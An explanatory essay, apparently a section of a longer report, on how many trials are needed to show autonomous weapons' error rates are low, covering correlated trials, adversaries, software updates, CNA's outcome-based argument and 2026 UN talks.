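Suppose that a machine classifies 100 aircraft in a test without a mistake. Its error rate could still be 1%, because a machine that errs once in 100 times on average has about a 37% chance of getting 100 right in a row. If p is the true error rate and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is

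(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a machine with an error rate of p or worse would pass at most one time in 20. They then say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below p. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
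| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Short tests also fail many good machines. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would still make at least one mistake in 299 trials about 78% of the time. If developers then fixed the mistake and repeated the test until the machine passed, the table's figures would not apply, because a poor machine can also pass if it has enough attempts.

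Comparing a machine with people takes more trials, because testers have to estimate both error rates. If people err at a rate a and the machine at a rate b, the number of trials that each needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference four times out of five. If people err 1% of the time and the machine 0.5%, each needs about 4,700 trials. On average, the people would make 47 errors and the machine 23 or 24. With error rates a tenth as high, each would need about 47,000 trials.

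No armed force could afford to fire thousands of expensive missiles at realistic targets for such a test. It could instead run the software on real traffic with the weapon disconnected and record what it would have attacked. This method suits air defence well. For nine out of ten alarms to be genuine in a war like Iraq in 2003, Patriot could mistake only about one friendly aircraft in 36,000 for a missile. Showing that it met this standard would take about 108,000 observations without an error. A radar near busy airports could collect that many in peacetime, although civil flights would not test how Patriot handled a damaged fighter returning with a dead radio.

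The trials also have to be independent. Playing the same video to a program 299 times is close to one trial, because the program will probably give the same answer each time. Trials on the same day share weather, terrain and equipment, so their errors tend to occur together. If testers run N trials in groups of m, and r measures how similar the results are within a group, those trials are worth only about

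N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 300 trials, 30 on each of ten days, and a modest r of 0.1, that comes to about 77. A perfect score would then rule out an error rate above about 4%, not 1%. Ten drones flying together over one village raise the same problem.

### When combat differs from the test

A test result applies to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a detector errs 0.1% of the time in clear views and 5% when smoke or trees hide part of the target. If a tenth of the test scenes are obscured, its average error rate is about 0.6%, which meets a 1% limit. In a battle where half the scenes are obscured, the same detector errs about 2.6% of the time. Running more of the original test would only measure the 0.6% more precisely.

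Testers can partly solve this by reporting results separately for each condition. A commander could then see that the detector was unsuitable for a smoky town. But every condition needs its own trials, so ten conditions would need 2,990 error-free trials to show that the error rate in each is below 1%. The testers also have to think of the conditions in advance. A good average for trucks would not reveal how the detector handled school buses if the tests had not included any.

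Simulated trials are cheap, but their results depend on the designers' assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a single non-military project, a robot arm for capturing debris in space. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as collisions and how hard the arm could grip. The arm appeared to meet some of these in simulation but ran into hardware limits on them when engineers tested it on a physical rig. Farrell and colleagues, who include specialists in proving software correct, consider the general problem of assuring the safety of autonomous systems unresolved.

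An enemy who adapts makes the problem worse, because the calculations above assume that situations arise about as often in combat as in the test. The enemy will look for situations in which the machine fails and create more of them. Suppose a paint pattern that appears in one scene in 10,000 makes a detector mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. A test with 2,995 scenes would have only about a one-in-four chance of including it. An enemy who found the pattern could paint it on every ambulance in a city and publicise the resulting deaths.

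An enemy may trick a frightened crew as easily as a faulty detector. But a crew warned by radio can start looking for the trick the same day, while a detector may keep making the same mistake until engineers retrain it.

The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An armed force could do this by paying a separate team to try to fool the weapon and giving the team time, money and access to captured enemy equipment. If the team succeeds, it has found a real weakness, but a failure is harder to interpret because a foreign army may have more people and several years to try. However many trials the team fails, the results can't establish how often the weapon would make errors in the next war.

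### After a software update

An update can make old test results irrelevant. Retraining a detector to recognise striped trucks may change how it classifies every other vehicle, because the same internal settings produce all of its answers. A small repair to the radio software might not affect the detector at all, so some updates need far less testing than others. But it is hard to tell which kind an update is before testing it.

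The US directive on autonomous weapons requires the military services to check that changes made after the first operational tests have not degraded critical safety features. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what senior officials approved. Engineers must also be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct dangerous behaviour discovered in use.

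Frequent updates make thorough testing difficult. A force that updates its drones every two weeks, and wants to show an error rate below 0.1% each time, needs about 214 error-free trials a day. It could rerun a large library of recorded scenes overnight, which would catch many new faults. But developers who see the results after every update will gradually tune the software to that library, so an independent team would have to keep some scenes secret from them and replace those scenes regularly.

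Delay can also kill people. If enemy drones are hitting a base every night, a new interceptor with a small chance of a wrong shot may be safer for the troops than no interceptor. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order for commanders to weigh the risk of waiting for counter-drone weapons against the risk of using them. The order allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk".

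It is sensible to avoid repeating tests needlessly, but somebody has to decide whether an update is material. The supplier's engineers know most about the update and have a reason to call it minor. Running a standard set of tests after every update would give the armed force its own evidence.

### CNA's argument for judging outcomes

An armed force can follow all of these test and review procedures and still shoot the wrong people. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, argued that international talks focused too much on whether a person controls the final shot and too little on how often weapons hit the wrong target.

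It supported this with cases in which people had made that final decision badly. In Afghanistan, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties. CNA still considered human judgment essential, but concluded that control should cover the whole process of choosing a target, including studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation.

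CNA used self-driving cars to show the danger of judging a machine by whether it follows the rules. It cited a study in which early self-driving cars were never at fault but were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, because they did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. That figure is out of date, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The later result strengthens CNA's main point, because researchers could obtain it only by counting crashes per mile.

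CNA recommended comparing the rate of wrong engagements by autonomous weapons with the rate for other weapons. It suggested that if the autonomous weapons had a lower rate, using them might count as a "feasible precaution", one of the practical steps the laws of war require attackers to take to spare civilians. A commander who had such a weapon and chose a less accurate one might then have to explain why.

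Relying on outcomes alone has drawbacks. An armed force learns the outcomes only after using the weapon, when the victims are already dead. Serious failures may also be too rare to show up in the first few years. And a count of wrong engagements omits deliberate crimes.

CNA partly answered the first two objections by proposing to start with easier missions, learn from them and move gradually to harder ones. It named air defence as an environment where civilians are rare or easy to identify. This example is unconvincing, since air-defence crews shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and Flight PS752. The approach still makes sense if commanders judge which missions are easy by how often past missions of that kind went wrong, rather than by how simple they look.

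### The latest UN text

The talks that CNA criticised take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a report on three years of work, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that complying with international law requires human judgment and control.

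Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the experts had earlier moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer wording is closer to the American directive's "appropriate levels" and leaves the same question open.

The final UN report dropped its references to reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and other countries for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it would be expected to object to such changes, but the omission is significant. The Pentagon's directive lists reliability and traceability among its principles for AI and requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit. The directive is therefore more demanding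 on testing than the UN text.

In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether it would be legally binding. In October, 163 states had supported a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate one. A binding treaty would be harder for a government to rewrite than an internal directive. But without a standard for reliability, a state could meet the treaty's requirement for human control with a supervisor who misses most of the machine's mistakes.

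### The evidence each claim needs

Anyone who claims that automation makes firing incidents less common, or more common, needs four kinds of evidence. The directive requires some of it.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline on the same task | A machine's error rate means little without one | Nothing |
| Incidents together with exposure | A count alone cannot show whether weapons became safer or just fired less | Data collection after fielding, but no published rate |
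| Tests of crew and machine together | Wrong firings depend on the machine's errors and on how many the crew catches | Trained operators and clear controls, but no measured catch rate |
| Monitoring after fielding | Enemies, software and crews change | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests |

To support the claim that machines will reduce incidents, a government should compare the machines with well-trained crews who have the same sensors, time and simple safeguards. Otherwise it may credit AI with the benefit of a new radar or a working friend-or-foe identification system. It also has to report the total number of incidents alongside the rate, in case commanders responded to the better rate by attacking many more targets.

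To show that weak supervision adds errors, critics need cases or experiments in which the supervision changes but the machine stays the same. A list of machines that failed isn't enough, because people fail at the same tasks. In an exercise, an armed force could randomly assign half the crews to approve each shot before it is fired and let the other half only veto shots. If the crews with only a veto allowed more wrong shots without intercepting more incoming missiles, that would be strong evidence for the critics. If the two groups did equally well, requiring approval would have achieved little in that exercise.

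Much of this evidence would reveal how to defeat a weapon, so governments have good reason to keep some of it secret. They could still give the full results to legislators or an independent inspector, and publish the number of trials, the number of errors and a general description of the test conditions.

Monitoring has to include a rule for when to stop using the weapon. Suppose tests suggest one wrong shot in 1,000, and the weapon makes three in its first 1,000 shots in combat. If the tests were right, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so this is a reason to investigate but not proof that the tests were wrong. Five or more would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time. An armed force could decide beforehand to withdraw the weapon if it made five, so that commanders would not have to argue about the number during a war. It would also need a way to find out what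 the weapon had hit, which is difficult with a drone that has no radio.
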